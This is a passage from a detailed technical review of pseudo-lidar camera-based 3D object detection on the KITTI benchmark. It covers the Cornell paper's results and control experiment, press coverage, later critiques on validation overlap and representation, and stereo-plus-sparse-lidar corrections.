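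Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network would not learn to take a plain average, so the demonstration only illustrates what can go wrong. They also blurred the depth in the same way before converting it to points, and gave these points to detectors trained on unblurred ones. AVOD's AP3D on moderate cars fell from 45.3 to 37.8 and F-PointNet's from 39.8 to 31.6. AVOD still did far better than any earlier camera method, so smeared edges alone can't account for how badly detectors did with depth in image form.

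### Results for cars

The table gives scores on the validation images for moderate cars at an IoU of 0.7.

| Detector | Input | APBEV | AP3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLF-mono | one camera, depth as image channels | 13.6 | 5.7 |
| AVOD | one camera, pseudo-lidar | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| F-PointNet | one camera, pseudo-lidar | 26.3 | 18.5 |
| 3DOP | two cameras, earlier method | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| MLF-stereo | two cameras, depth as image channels | 19.5 | 9.8 |
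| AVOD (control) | two cameras, depth as image channels | 11.9 | 6.6 |
| F-PointNet | two cameras, pseudo-lidar | 51.8 | 39.8 |
| AVOD | two cameras, pseudo-lidar | 56.8 | 45.3 |
| F-PointNet | lidar and one camera | 82.2 | 68.8 |
| AVOD | lidar and one camera | 86.5 | 73.5 |

The best pseudo-lidar score, 45.3, is about 35 points above MLF-stereo's 9.8, and the gap to lidar shrank from 64 points to 28. The gain in points is a safer figure than the ratio, which is more than four to one. Ratios to the old scores mean little because MLF-stereo was barely above the 9.09 that a single correct box could earn under KITTI's old scoring rule.

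The control experiment is the strongest evidence in the paper. MLF-stereo differed from the new method in several ways, including its detector and stereo network, so comparing the two could not show which difference mattered. The group therefore kept AVOD and the retrained PSMNet and changed only the form of the depth. They removed AVOD's map branch and gave the image branch five extra channels for each pixel's three coordinates, its disparity and its straight-line distance from the camera. AP3D fell from 45.3 to 6.6. The detector failed to place cars in depth even though its input still contained every number needed to compute the point cloud.

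The control is weak, though, because AVOD was built to find objects on a map, with the image as support, and the group made no other changes to help it work from the image alone. MLF-stereo, which was designed for that input, scored higher using a different stereo network. The 6.6 is therefore probably lower than what a well-designed detector could score with depth in image form. The result still shows that supplying accurate 3D coordinates is not enough.

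A parallel paper, *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud* (2019), applied the same idea to a single camera. In the Cornell group's own single-camera tests, pseudo-lidar roughly tripled the earlier method's AP3D, from 5.7 to 17.2 or 18.5, but stereo did much better. The single-camera depth network, DORN, had trained on 23,488 KITTI images, over six times as many as the retrained PSMNet, and some of them may have been validation images. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the DORN results as an upper limit for one camera at the time.

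### How much the quality of the depth mattered

The paper's abstract attributes most of the gap between cameras and lidar to how the depth data is represented, not to its quality. The group's tests of different stereo methods complicate that claim. The scores below are AP3D for cars at moderate difficulty and an IoU of 0.7, all with pseudo-lidar.

| Source of the disparity | AVOD | F-PointNet |
|---|---|---|
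| DispNet-S | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| DispNet-C | 26.2 | 29.2 |
| SPS-stereo (no neural network) | 28.3 | not reported |
| PSMNet, as released | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| PSMNet, retrained on detection images | 45.3 | 39.8 |

MLF-stereo also used DispNet. Converting DispNet's depth to a point cloud and using a lidar detector raised the score from 9.8 to about 27. Replacing DispNet with a retrained PSMNet, while keeping the point cloud format and the detector, added another 18 points. By this measure, better depth contributed about as much as the new format. But in the control, the retrained PSMNet's depth was almost useless in image form, so the gain from better depth depended on converting it to a point cloud.

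The first four rows are surprisingly alike, given how much the stereo methods differ on KITTI's separate stereo matching benchmark, which measures the share of pixels with a badly wrong disparity. PSMNet had 1.86%, SPS-stereo 3.84% and DispNet-C 4.32%, yet F-PointNet did better with DispNet-C than with the released PSMNet. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the benchmark accepts any disparity within three pixels of the truth, but the same disparity error causes a larger depth error at long range. An error just under three pixels could move a car from 50 m to about 81 m. Second, F-PointNet works on individual points and may be more easily misled by stray ones than AVOD, which pools points into squares.

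The point clouds from the two versions of PSMNet were similar nearby, but at long range the released version's points strayed noticeably from the lidar points. The 18-point gain therefore seems to come largely from distant cars. The group expected more improvement from training the depth network and the detector together, so that the depth network could learn which errors hurt detection most.

### How close the cameras came to lidar

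Claims that the method nearly matches lidar are based on a small part of the results. The next table compares AVOD's AP3D for cars with pseudo-lidar from two cameras and with real lidar, again on the validation images.

| Cars | IoU threshold | Pseudo-lidar | Lidar | Pseudo-lidar as a share of lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 98% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 76.4 | 89.2 | 86% |
| Hard | 0.5 | 61.2 | 88.2 | 69% |
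| Easy | 0.7 | 61.9 | 82.8 | 75% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 45.3 | 73.5 | 62% |
| Hard | 0.7 | 39.0 | 67.1 | 58% |

For easy cars at the looser threshold, an IoU of 0.5, the cameras come within two points of lidar. Their score drops when the cars are farther away or partly hidden, and it drops again at the stricter threshold. At an IoU of 0.5, lidar's scores hardly change between easy and hard cars, while the cameras lose 27 points.

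The scores for pedestrians and cyclists were lower. F-PointNet's AP3D on moderately difficult pedestrians was 27.4 with pseudo-lidar and 56.5 with lidar. For cyclists, it was 25.2 with pseudo-lidar and 50.9 with lidar. Pseudo-lidar's scores were about half of lidar's, far too low to replace it in a car that has to avoid people. Wang and colleagues presented these results as a starting point because no earlier camera-based method had reported 3D results for pedestrians or cyclists.

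On KITTI's hidden test set, AVOD with pseudo-lidar scored 37.2 on moderate cars, against 71.9 for the lidar version on the official leaderboard. Wang and colleagues saw a similar gap on the validation and test images and concluded that they had not simply tuned the method to the validation data. That is only partly convincing, because the pseudo-lidar score was 8.1 points lower on the test images than on the validation images, while the lidar score was only 1.6 points lower, so the gap grew from 28 to 35 points. One version of their paper gives the main validation result as 37.9 instead of 45.3, and some press coverage quotes the lower figure. Both versions give 37.2 for the test set, which is the fairest single number for what the method achieved in 2018.

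For pedestrians on the test set, AVOD scored 19.0 with pseudo-lidar and 42.8 with lidar. For cyclists, AVOD scored 9.1 with pseudo-lidar and 52.2 with lidar, while F-PointNet scored 2.8 and 56.8. The 9.1 is almost certainly the old scoring rule's 9.09 again, which would mean that AVOD found fewer than a tenth of the cyclists. Wang and colleagues suspect that the networks had overfitted to the few cyclists in KITTI's training images. The 2D detector that the group used for the test images also hurt F-PointNet's cyclist score. It could recognise bicycles but not cyclists, so its boxes did not reliably include the rider, and a parked bicycle counted as a false detection.

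The precision-recall curves on the test set show that the camera version found far fewer of the real cars than lidar did, and the group calls missed detections one of the method's major problems. Under KITTI's rules, however, a car that the software detects but places 2 m too far away also counts as missed, and the group's example images include both misplaced cars and cars with no box at all. The difference matters a great deal for planning, because a car in roughly the right place still gives the planner something to brake for. One of the cars with no box was close to the camera and partly hidden behind another object. The group attributes this miss to noisy disparities around the edges where one object hides another.

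### What the abstract's figures compare

The abstract announces a rise in detection accuracy for objects within 30 m from 22% to 74%. Readers could easily take that to mean that the method detects 74% of nearby cars, or that it improved stereo detection by that much. The figures are APBEV scores for easy cars at an IoU of 0.7, so they ignore errors in height. The 22 belongs to MLF-mono, which used one camera, and the 74 to AVOD with pseudo-lidar from two. (The results table has 74.9 for this score in one version of the paper and 74.0 in the other.)

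The comparison is fairer than it sounds because the 22 was the best published camera result in that column. The older stereo method 3DOP scored 12.6, and MLF-stereo had no published score for easy cars. But some of the rise came from adding a second camera. With a single camera, AVOD using pseudo-lidar scored 33.7 and F-PointNet 40.6. In full 3D, the score for easy cars rose from 10.5 to 61.9, compared with 82.8 for lidar.

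### Limits and proposals

Wang and colleagues expected cameras with a higher resolution than KITTI's 0.4 megapixels to significantly improve results at long range. In the follow-up paper, You and colleagues still identified distant objects as the method's main weakness and aimed to correct it.

The method was also slow. It took about a second to process one image, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m in that time. The group had not optimized the software for speed and thought it could become several orders of magnitude faster, for example by estimating a coarse depth map first and then refining it. Converting depth to points takes very little time.

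The Cornell researchers still saw uses for lidar. In the introduction, they called reliance on any single sensor a safety risk, and in the conclusion they suggested that cameras could serve as a backup if the lidar fails. They also suggested that expensive cars with lidar could continuously train the camera software for cheaper models without it. Each lidar measurement would give the camera network the true distance to an object, much as KITTI's lidar had already supplied the training data for PSMNet. Finally, they proposed combining lidar's accurate but sparse points with the camera's dense but less accurate ones.

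The Cornell researchers modestly described their discovery as "the correction of a systemic inefficiency rather than a novel algorithm", but they thought it plausible that image-based 3D detection for self-driving cars would become a reality in the near future.

### How the press reported it

The paper first appeared in December 2018, but most of the coverage came the following spring. On 22 April 2019, Elon Musk told Tesla investors that "anyone relying on LiDAR is doomed". Within days, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Was Right* presented the Cornell work as support for him. The article wrongly said that the researchers had made the 3D data nearly as precise as a laser scanner's by placing their cameras higher up, behind the windscreen. The researchers used KITTI's existing recordings, and the control experiment scored 6.6 with the same cameras in the same place. They contacted Gizmodo, which added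 a correction on 25 April explaining that software rotates the point cloud to produce a view from above, but the correction still described the accuracy as on par with lidar.

The Robot Report's *Researchers back Tesla's non-LiDAR approach to self-driving cars* likewise described "nearly LiDAR's accuracy" at a fraction of the cost. It added that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, had outlined an almost identical strategy at the investor event. InsideEVs' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree* repeated Gizmodo's account and listed the Cornell group among the experts who sided with Musk. In the group's own results, cameras matched lidar only for the easiest cars under the looser test.

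Some trade coverage was more careful. Vision Systems Design's *Cornell University study suggests stereo camera systems could replace LiDAR* (2019) compared the cameras' score of 37.9 with lidar's 66 and said cameras could not yet fully replace lidar, although it claimed nearly the same accuracy in its opening sentence. In June, Kara (2019) wrote in *Cornell’s ‘pseudo-lidar’ advances vision-based, 3D object recognition for autonomous driving* that the scores ranged from 25% to 100% of lidar's, depending on the detector and the type of scene, and were too low for a car to drive itself. The lower end of that range matches the single-camera results for cars in the hard category, and the cyclist scores on the test set were lower still.

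The idea reached Tesla in some form. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, written when the company dropped radar from its driving software in 2021, reports that Karpathy had told a conference the year before that Tesla was using a "pseudo-lidar" technique. Kilian Weinberger, the Cornell paper's senior author, told the magazine that the gap between cameras and lidar had narrowed. He also thought Tesla was probably inferring distance from learned visual cues, because its front-facing cameras were too close together to triangulate. If so, the nearest equivalent in the Cornell experiment is the single-camera version, with which AVOD scored 17.2 on moderate cars, rather than the stereo version, with which it scored 45.3. The 17.2 is not an estimate of Tesla's own accuracy, because Tesla had far more video to learn from than the Cornell group did.

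## Why pseudo-lidar worked, and how much of the gain was real

The Cornell group credited most of its gain to the point cloud. In 2020 and 2021, three other groups tested that explanation and the scores behind it. They worked mostly with a single camera, where pseudo-lidar's scores of 17.2 and 18.5 AP3D on moderate-difficulty cars turned out to be inflated. The stereo scores don't have this problem, but they don't show that a detector needs a point cloud either.

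### The same coordinates in image form

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pseudo-LiDAR Representation*, rebuilt the F-PointNet version of pseudo-lidar with the same depth estimates and 2D detections. For each detected car, they cropped the matching region from the depth map and used the camera's calibration to calculate every pixel's *X*, *Y* and *Z* position in metres. The Cornell method passes these positions on as an unordered list of points, whereas Ma and colleagues kept the pixel layout, storing them as a small square image with *X*, *Y* and *Z* in place of red, green and blue.

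With one camera, the image version scored 18.4 AP3D on cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI's validation images, the same as the paper's re-run of the original point cloud method. With stereo depth from PSMNet, the image version scored 40.1 and the point cloud version 39.8.

The tie is less surprising than it looks, because the two detectors perform the same arithmetic on the same numbers. PointNet, the network inside F-PointNet, applies the same calculation to each point separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points. A convolution one pixel wide, followed by a maximum over the whole patch, does exactly this, and PointNet's official code implements it that way. The tie shows that storing coordinates as an image does no harm. The Cornell group blamed filters that blend neighbouring pixels, but the tie doesn't test that explanation, because a filter one pixel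 wide doesn't blend them.

Another experiment in the same paper does test this, by comparing an 18-layer point network with ResNet-18, a standard image network whose 3 by 3 filters blend neighbours. The image network scored 21.3 and the point network 20.5. On hard cars they scored 19.1 and 17.0, a gap that Ma and colleagues put down to the surrounding pixels helping with distant and partly hidden cars. So blending neighbours helped a little, at least inside a crop around one car. Their finished detector, PatchNet, scored 22.0 with one camera and 42.5 with two. The two-camera score is better than F-PointNet's with the same stereo depth, but below the 45.3 that AVOD scored on its map seen from above.

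They also varied what PatchNet received for each pixel. Here *u* and *v* are the pixel's column and row in the photograph.

| Input for each pixel | AP3D, moderate cars |
|---|---|
| *Z* (distance only) | 3.5 |
| *u*, *v*, *Z* | 15.7 |
| *X*, *Z* | 18.3 |
| *X*, *Y*, *Z* | 22.0 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from converting pixel positions to metres, because the conversion builds the camera's calibration into the input. Their results only partly support this. Full coordinates scored 18.5 points higher than distance alone, but 12.2 of those points came from adding the unconverted pixel position. The conversion added the other 6.3. A crop of distances alone probably scores so badly because it doesn't show which part of the photograph it came from. A network could in principle do the conversion, but it would have to learn to multiply two of its inputs, which ordinary layers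 do only approximately.

### Why the Cornell control failed with the same coordinates

In the Cornell control experiment, AVOD also received *X*, *Y* and *Z* in metres for every pixel, yet it scored 6.6. Poor depth doesn't explain the low score, because Ma's stereo version also used PSMNet and scored 40.1.

The biggest difference is when each method isolates the car. In Ma's version, a 2D detector finds the car first, and the network receives only the pixels from that part of the image and fits one box. In the control, AVOD runs its filters over the whole image without the map it normally uses to find and place objects, so it has to locate every car from the front view and estimate its distance.

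AVOD's poor fit to the task can't be the whole explanation. MLF-stereo was designed for depth in image form, yet it also did far worse than lidar detectors given point clouds from the same family of depth network. MLF-stereo does examine the image region by region, but it follows Faster R-CNN, a 2D detector that filters the whole image before cropping out regions. This suggests that cropping before filtering matters, perhaps because it keeps unrelated objects out of the calculation.

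One result points the other way. PatchNet compares each pixel's distance with the average for its crop, treats the more distant pixels as background, and leaves them out when it summarises the car. Without this step its score fell only from 22.0 to 20.6, so a moderate amount of background does little damage. Neither group tested one detector on the same coordinates cropped before the filters and then after them, which would settle the matter. The control's low score of 6.6 remains unexplained.

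Part of the disagreement is over the word "representation". The Cornell group used it for the whole change from a depth map to points in metric space, while Ma and colleagues used it only for the choice between a list of points and an image. Both papers support converting the depth to metres and processing each object separately. A point cloud is one convenient way to do that, and it allows a detector designer to reuse existing lidar software.

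### Validation images in the depth training data

KITTI's organisers built several benchmarks from the same drives around Karlsruhe. Researchers usually train single-camera depth networks on 23,488 KITTI images known as the Eigen split. They usually check 3D detectors on a separate list of 3,769 validation images. In *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?* (2020), Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues found that 1,226 of the validation images, or 32.5%, were also in the depth training set. The depth network had already learned from lidar measurements of those scenes, so its distance estimates there were better than they would be on a new street.

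Wang and colleagues had warned about this overlap, so they called their single-camera scores an upper limit. But they underestimated how large the overlap was, and an earlier version of their paper put it at "a few" images. Later pseudo-lidar papers, including the PatchNet paper, used the same depth network, DORN.

To measure the effect, Simonelli and colleagues used BTS, another depth network, because DORN's training code was not public. They took one version that BTS's developers had trained on the Eigen split, and trained a second themselves on 22,287 images from other places, excluding every image taken within 200 m of a detection image and every image from the same recordings. They then ran two detectors on the depth estimates. The scores are AP3D for moderate cars under KITTI's newer rule with 40 recall levels, so they can't be compared with the 2018 scores of 17.2 and 18.5.

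| Detector | Depth training images | Validation | Hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-lidar | Eigen split | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| PatchNet | Eigen split | 18.2 | 8.7 |
| Pseudo-lidar | other places only | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| PatchNet | other places only | 10.6 | 7.4 |

Training the depth model on other data cut the validation scores by 4.1 and 7.7 points. The test scores changed by about a point or less, one up and one down, as expected if the overlap had inflated only the validation scores. Depth estimates on the validation images also got worse, with the average error rising from 7.2% to 10.5% of the true distance.

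Simonelli and colleagues conclude that separating the places did not remove the bias. Validation scores still exceeded test scores by up to 10 points for easy cars, compared with a typical 3 to 5 for detectors that work directly from the photograph. For the moderate cars in the table, the gap after separation is only 2.5 and 3.1 points, but it grew again, to between 5.2 and 6.2, when they improved the way PatchNet ranks its boxes. Some excess over the typical gap therefore seems real, but its size depends on the version of the detector. They suspect that streets in the training and validation images look alike, and they recommend comparing these methods only on the hidden test set.

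On that test set, most of the single-camera gain disappears. MLF-mono, the earlier method whose score pseudo-lidar appeared to have tripled, scores 5.2 in Ma and colleagues' table of official results. When Simonelli and colleagues ran pseudo-lidar, it scored 6.4 with one set of depth estimates and 8.5 with another. MonoDIS, their own detector, which uses no depth map, scored 12.2.

The finding concerns single-camera depth networks, so it does not undermine the Cornell stereo results. The 45.3 comes from the version of PSMNet that the Cornell group retrained to avoid a similar overlap. Even so, the score was 8.1 points lower on the test set than on the validation images, so pseudo-lidar can look better on validation images without shared data.

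### Distance as the main source of error

Simonelli and colleagues also measured which part of a predicted box lowers the score most when it is wrong. They took the boxes from four single-camera detectors, replaced one part at a time with the true value, and scored them again. M3D-RPN and MonoDIS predict boxes directly from the photograph, while the other two use estimated depth maps.

| AP3D, moderate cars | M3D-RPN | MonoDIS | Pseudo-lidar | PatchNet |
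|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes as predicted | 10.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 16.2 |
| True heading | 11.8 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 17.4 |
| True size | 10.5 | 12.6 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| True sideways and vertical position | 17.5 | 22.2 | 20.4 | 25.6 |
| True distance | 28.4 | 38.0 | 35.2 | 41.9 |

Correct distances raised every detector's score to between 2.6 and 3.1 times its starting value. Correct headings or sizes added less than 3 points. Some of the gain from correcting the sideways and vertical position probably also comes from undoing distance errors, which shift the box along the line of sight. The overlap inflates the two depth-map methods' scores in the first row, so the test may understate how much distance errors lower those scores.

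This limits how far the Cornell argument extends. Two cameras gave accurate depth that detectors used poorly until the group represented it differently. Depth from one camera was poor, and even a detector that used it in the best available form lost most of its score to errors in distance.

Pseudo-lidar methods also had a fault that was easier to fix. They ranked their boxes by the 2D detector's confidence, which reflects how sure the detector is that it has found a car, not whether the car's estimated distance is right. A clearly visible car placed 5 m too far away could therefore rank near the top, where false detections lower average precision the most. Simonelli and colleagues added an output that estimates the quality of each 3D box. In training, they paired each box with another chosen at random and taught the network to predict whether the first had the smaller error. Averaged over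 many pairs, the correct output for a box is the share of training objects on which the detector does no better, so the network learns to rank boxes by their 3D accuracy.

On the test set, this raised pseudo-lidar from 8.5 to 11.0 and PatchNet from 10.2 to 12.5. The best published single-camera score in the comparison was 13.3.

### One network trained on depth first and boxes second

In *Is Pseudo-Lidar needed for Monocular 3D Object detection?*, Park, Ambruș and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute (2021) kept the depth training but dropped the depth map from the finished detector. They first trained their network, DD3D, on about 15 million images to predict the distance at each pixel. Lidar supplied the correct distances, so nobody had to label the images. They then trained the same network to predict 3D boxes. The distance and box predictions share every layer except the last, so nearly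 all of what the network learned about distance carried over.

For each box, DD3D predicts the distance to the object's centre and the centre's position in the image, then converts these into a position in metres. In their 2022 survey, Ma and colleagues call this result lifting, because the conversion to 3D comes at the end. Pseudo-lidar is data lifting, because it converts the input before detection. DD3D also scales its distances by the camera's focal length, so the team could train it on one set of cameras and then use it on KITTI's.

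For comparison, the team built a strong pseudo-lidar detector. They trained its depth network on front-camera images from the same collection, then on KITTI images taken more than 50 m from any detection image. The scores are for cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty level.

| | DD3D | Pseudo-lidar |
|---|---|---|
| APBEV, validation | 29.4 | 30.1 |
| APBEV, hidden test set | 22.6 | 18.6 |
| AP3D, hidden test set | 16.3 | 13.1 |

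Pseudo-lidar and DD3D were level on the validation images, but on the test set pseudo-lidar's score dropped by 11.5 points and DD3D's by 6.8. Park and colleagues think that the extra training on KITTI fitted pseudo-lidar's depth network too closely to details of those images. But without that training, pseudo-lidar's validation score fell from 30.1 to 19.1. A company using pseudo-lidar would therefore need lidar recordings made alongside its own cameras on the streets where it planned to drive, while DD3D would need only the labelled boxes.

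The comparison is less clean than the paper's title suggests. The "pseudo-lidar" detector follows PatchNet and processes crops of coordinates and colours as images, so neither detector used a point cloud. The experiment compares a detector that must rely on a finished depth map with one that can learn from the photograph which distances to trust. DD3D also used a larger network for detection. For the test set, it may also have learned from more labelled images, because the paper describes training it on KITTI's 7,481-image training set and the pseudo-lidar detector on a 3,712-image portion of that set.

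The benefit of depth training has firmer support. Park and colleagues trained DD3D on 136,571 nuScenes images, once to predict distance and once to draw flat 2D boxes, with the same number of steps each time. After the same detection training, the distance version scored 21.8 APBEV on KITTI's validation images and the 2D version scored 20.5. Without the 15 million lidar-labelled images, the large version of DD3D scored 18.7 instead of 29.4.

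In a follow-up, *Depth Is All You Need for Monocular 3D Detection*, Park, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the network on distances and boxes at the same time, using lidar recordings from the streets where they would test it. This raised AP3D on KITTI's test set from 16.3 to 17.6. The car still needed only a camera when driving, but lidar had supplied the training targets.

### Newer depth networks in the old method

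Depth networks have improved a great deal since 2018, but a pseudo-lidar detector using newer ones scored below a 2020 result. Ajadalu (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Depth Backbones and Semantic Cues*, fed depth from two newer single-camera networks to PointRCNN, a standard lidar detector, and trained the detector from scratch each time. AP3D for moderate cars was 10.5 with NeWCRFs, a network trained for driving scenes, and 9.8 with Depth Anything V2, a general-purpose network adapted to outdoor distances. PatchNet had scored 16.8 on the same validation images in 2020 under the same scoring rule, although its depth network had been trained on some of those images. MonoDTR, a 2022 detector with no point cloud step, scored 18.6.

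Ajadalu reports only validation scores and does not mention the overlap or state which images the depth networks were trained on. This omission matters most for NeWCRFs, because *NeW CRFs* (2022), the paper that introduced it, describes one version trained on the Eigen split, which contains a third of the validation images, and another trained on KITTI's official depth split. If Ajadalu used the Eigen version, the model's score of 10.5 is probably too high, and its lead of 0.7 over Depth Anything V2 could come from the overlap alone.

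Ajadalu also checked the distances directly, taking the median estimated depth inside each object's true 2D box and counting it as correct if it was within 1.5 m of the distance to the object's centre. Within 20 m, NeWCRFs was correct for 60.6% of cars and Depth Anything V2 for 59.8%. The test is unfair to cars because a car's rear is about 2 m closer than its centre, so even perfect depth would fail for a car seen squarely from behind. It suits pedestrians better because they measure little from front to back. NeWCRFs was correct for 67.7% of pedestrians and Depth Anything V2 for 18.9%. The detection scores don't reflect this difference because Ajadalu tested detection only on cars.

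## Correcting stereo depth for distant objects

Stereo depth estimation tends to place a whole distant car too near or too far. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You et al.) shows a KITTI example in which PSMNet's points for one car formed a recognisable group but lay about 2 m from the car, completely outside its true box. Consistent with this, the paper's improved stereo method scored about as well as lidar in bird's-eye-view detection at IoU thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, but fell well behind at stricter thresholds.

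An error shared by every point on an object is easier to correct than random scatter, because one accurate distance measurement could in principle move the whole object into place. The group first retrained the stereo network to make smaller errors at long range, then used a few lidar points to correct the remaining errors.

### Training on depth instead of disparity

PSMNet learns by reducing its disparity error, so an error of a given size counts the same for a distant car as for a near one, although it misplaces the distant car much more. Yurong You and colleagues instead trained the network to reduce its depth error in metres, so that large mistakes at long range count for more.

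This left a problem in PSMNet's cost volume, which has one slice for each candidate shift. The network's convolutions blend neighbouring slices in the same way throughout the volume. With KITTI's cameras, shifts of 85 and 86 pixels correspond to 4.58 m and 4.53 m, so blending them moves a point by a few centimetres. Shifts of 5 and 6 pixels correspond to 78 m and 65 m, so blending them can move a point by 10 m or more. Half of the 192 candidate shifts, from 96 to 191 pixels, cover distances between 2 and 4 m, while only five cover distances between 40 and 80 m.

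The new network, SDN (stereo depth network), rearranges the cost volume into slices for depths from 1 m to 80 m, one metre apart. To fill the slice for 50 m, it calculates the matching shift, 7.8 pixels, and takes a weighted average of the entries for 7 and 8. Later convolutions then always blend depths a metre apart, rather than depths that may be much farther apart. The rearrangement adds no information about distant objects, since the 40 slices beyond 40 m come from the same few shifts.

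The median depth error fell from 1.24 m to 0.89 m between 40 and 50 m, and from 2.43 m to 1.73 m between 60 and 70 m. Within 10 m it rose from 4 cm to 7 cm, which hardly matters for detection. Between 60 and 70 m, the mean error improved much less, from 6.03 m to 5.82 m, so large errors remained.

With PointRCNN as the detector, AP3D for moderate cars at an IoU of 0.7 rose from 44.9 to 46.8 with the new training target, and to 50.1 when the new cost volume was added. With AVOD, the two changes together added only 1.5 points. For cars between 30 and 50 m away, PointRCNN's score rose from 6.9 to 11.3, still far below the 51.5 scored with lidar.

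### Four lidar beams

To correct the remaining error, You and colleagues added a few exact distances from lidar. They kept only the points in four narrow bands of vertical angle, 0.8° apart, from KITTI's 64-beam lidar recordings, to imitate a much cheaper 4-beam sensor. The beams point almost horizontally. On a flat road, all four pass over the roof of a 1.5 m tall car 5 m away, and three hit the same car at 30 m. The beams therefore cover distant cars, where stereo is weakest, better than near ones.

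The correction algorithm spreads these few distances to the rest of the stereo points in four steps:

1. Convert the stereo depth map into points, and link each point to its ten nearest neighbours in space.
2. For each point, find a set of weights, adding up to 1, with which the depths of its neighbours combine to give its own depth. Many sets of weights do this, and the algorithm picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.
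3. Project each lidar point into the camera image, find the stereo point that came from the same pixel, and replace its depth with the lidar's.
4. Keep the weights and the lidar depths fixed, and solve for all the other depths so that each point still matches the weighted combination of its neighbours as closely as possible.

If *Z* is the list of stereo depths, *W* the table of weights and *G* the list of lidar depths, steps 2 and 4 are two least-squares problems:

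*W* = argmin ‖*Z* − *WZ*‖², where each row of *W* adds up to 1 and only neighbours have weights

*Z′* = argmin ‖*Z′* − *WZ′*‖², where *Z′* equals *G* at the lidar points

The weights describe the local shape of a surface but not its distance. Suppose a point on a car has a stereo depth of 50.4 m and, for simplicity, only two neighbours, at 50.2 m and 50.8 m. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3. A lidar beam hits the first neighbour and measures 48.2 m, so stereo had placed it 2 m too far away. If the other two points also move 2 m closer, to 48.4 m and 48.8 m, the old weights still fit exactly: 2/3 × 48.2 + 1/3 × 48.8 = 48.4.

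This works for any number of points. Adding the same amount δ to every depth adds δ to every weighted combination, because the weights add up to 1. If the old depths satisfied *WZ* = *Z*, the shifted depths satisfy the same equation, so one lidar point can move a whole car without bending it. (Multiplying every depth by the same factor also satisfies the equation, but over the length of a car the two corrections are nearly the same.)

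A correction based on only one lidar point would also move the road and the buildings, because cars touch the road and, with nine or more neighbours per point, the links usually join almost the whole scene into one or two connected pieces. In practice, the four beams also hit other cars, walls and parts of the road. Each measurement holds nearby points in place, and the least-squares solution spreads any disagreement between measurements over the points between them.

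The table gives PointRCNN's AP3D for cars at an IoU of 0.7 on KITTI's validation images.

| Source of the points | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo, original PSMNet | 62.3 | 44.9 | 41.6 |
| Stereo, improved network | 67.9 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Four lidar beams alone | 56.1 | 53.1 | 51.5 |
| Improved stereo, with lidar depths only at the pixels they hit | 72.0 | 56.1 | 54.1 |
| Improved stereo, with lidar depths spread to neighbours | 75.1 | 63.8 | 57.4 |
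| Full 64-beam lidar | 89.2 | 78.9 | 77.9 |

On moderate and hard cars, the four beams alone beat the improved stereo, even though PointRCNN had only a few lines of points and no image. Much of the combined system's benefit therefore comes from having some lidar. But adding the cameras raised the four beams' score on moderate cars by 10.7. The spreading step accounts for 7.7 of that gain, since inserting the lidar depths without spreading them gave a score of 56.1.

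The paper describes the combined system as almost on par with a 64-beam lidar. That is fair at an IoU of 0.5, where the system scores 86.9 on moderate cars and lidar scores 89.8. At 0.7 the gap is 15 points, and for cars between 30 and 50 m away the system scores 31.5 against lidar's 51.5. Pedestrian detection also improved. F-PointNet's AP3D on moderate pedestrians rose from 27.4 with the original stereo network to 32.9 with the improved one and 44.4 with the four beams added, compared with 56.5 for full lidar.

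On KITTI's hidden test set, PointRCNN scored 44.6 on moderate cars with improved stereo, 54.7 with the four beams added and 75.8 with full lidar. The combined system therefore trailed lidar by 21 points, compared with 15 on the validation set. The four beams also came from an expensive, accurate and carefully calibrated sensor, so a real cheap sensor might do worse.

The algorithm needs no training and, after some optimisation, takes 90 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor. Later work has trained networks to make the correction instead. *LiDAR Prompted Spatio-Temporal Multi-View Stereo for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a network that estimates depth from several camera images, guided by 8 or 16 lidar scan lines, and tests it on KITTI and two other driving datasets that were not used in training.

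### Using detection errors to retrain the depth network

In all these versions, the depth network finished training before the detector started, so it got no feedback about which depth errors made the detector's boxes wrong. About 90% of the pixels in KITTI's images show background, and most of the rest show objects within 20 m, so a network that treats all pixels alike learns mainly from the road, buildings and nearby cars.

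Qian, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection*, connected the depth and detection networks so that detection errors could also be used to adjust the depth network. Neural networks train by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each internal number would change the final error. This requires every step between the depth map and the predicted box to respond smoothly to small changes. The formula that turns a pixel's depth into a point meets this requirement, but the next step, sorting points into a grid, does not.

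A grid-based lidar detector typically records 1 for a cell that contains a point and 0 for an empty one. Moving a point within its cell doesn't change these values. When the point crosses into the next cell, one value jumps from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The depth network therefore gets no indication of which way to move the point.

The group replaced the 0 or 1 with a value that falls off gradually with distance from the centre of the cell. A point *d* metres from the centre contributes e^(−*d*²/0.01), which is 1 at the centre, 0.78 at 5 cm and 0.37 at 10 cm. Each cell averages the contributions of its own points and adds a smaller share from the 26 cells around it. If more points in a cell would improve the detector's box, backpropagation can now move points in from neighbouring cells by changing their depths.

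PointRCNN works directly on points, without a grid. Pseudo-lidar has about 300,000 points per image, while the lidar has about 18,000 in the same field of view, so the group kept one point for each direction in which a lidar beam would have measured. The detection error then adjusts the depths of the remaining points, which are about 4% of the pixels, compared with 70% for the grid detector. With both detectors, the group kept the ordinary depth error as part of the training target. Without it, the depth network and the detector could learn depth values that work together on the training images but no longer match real distances.

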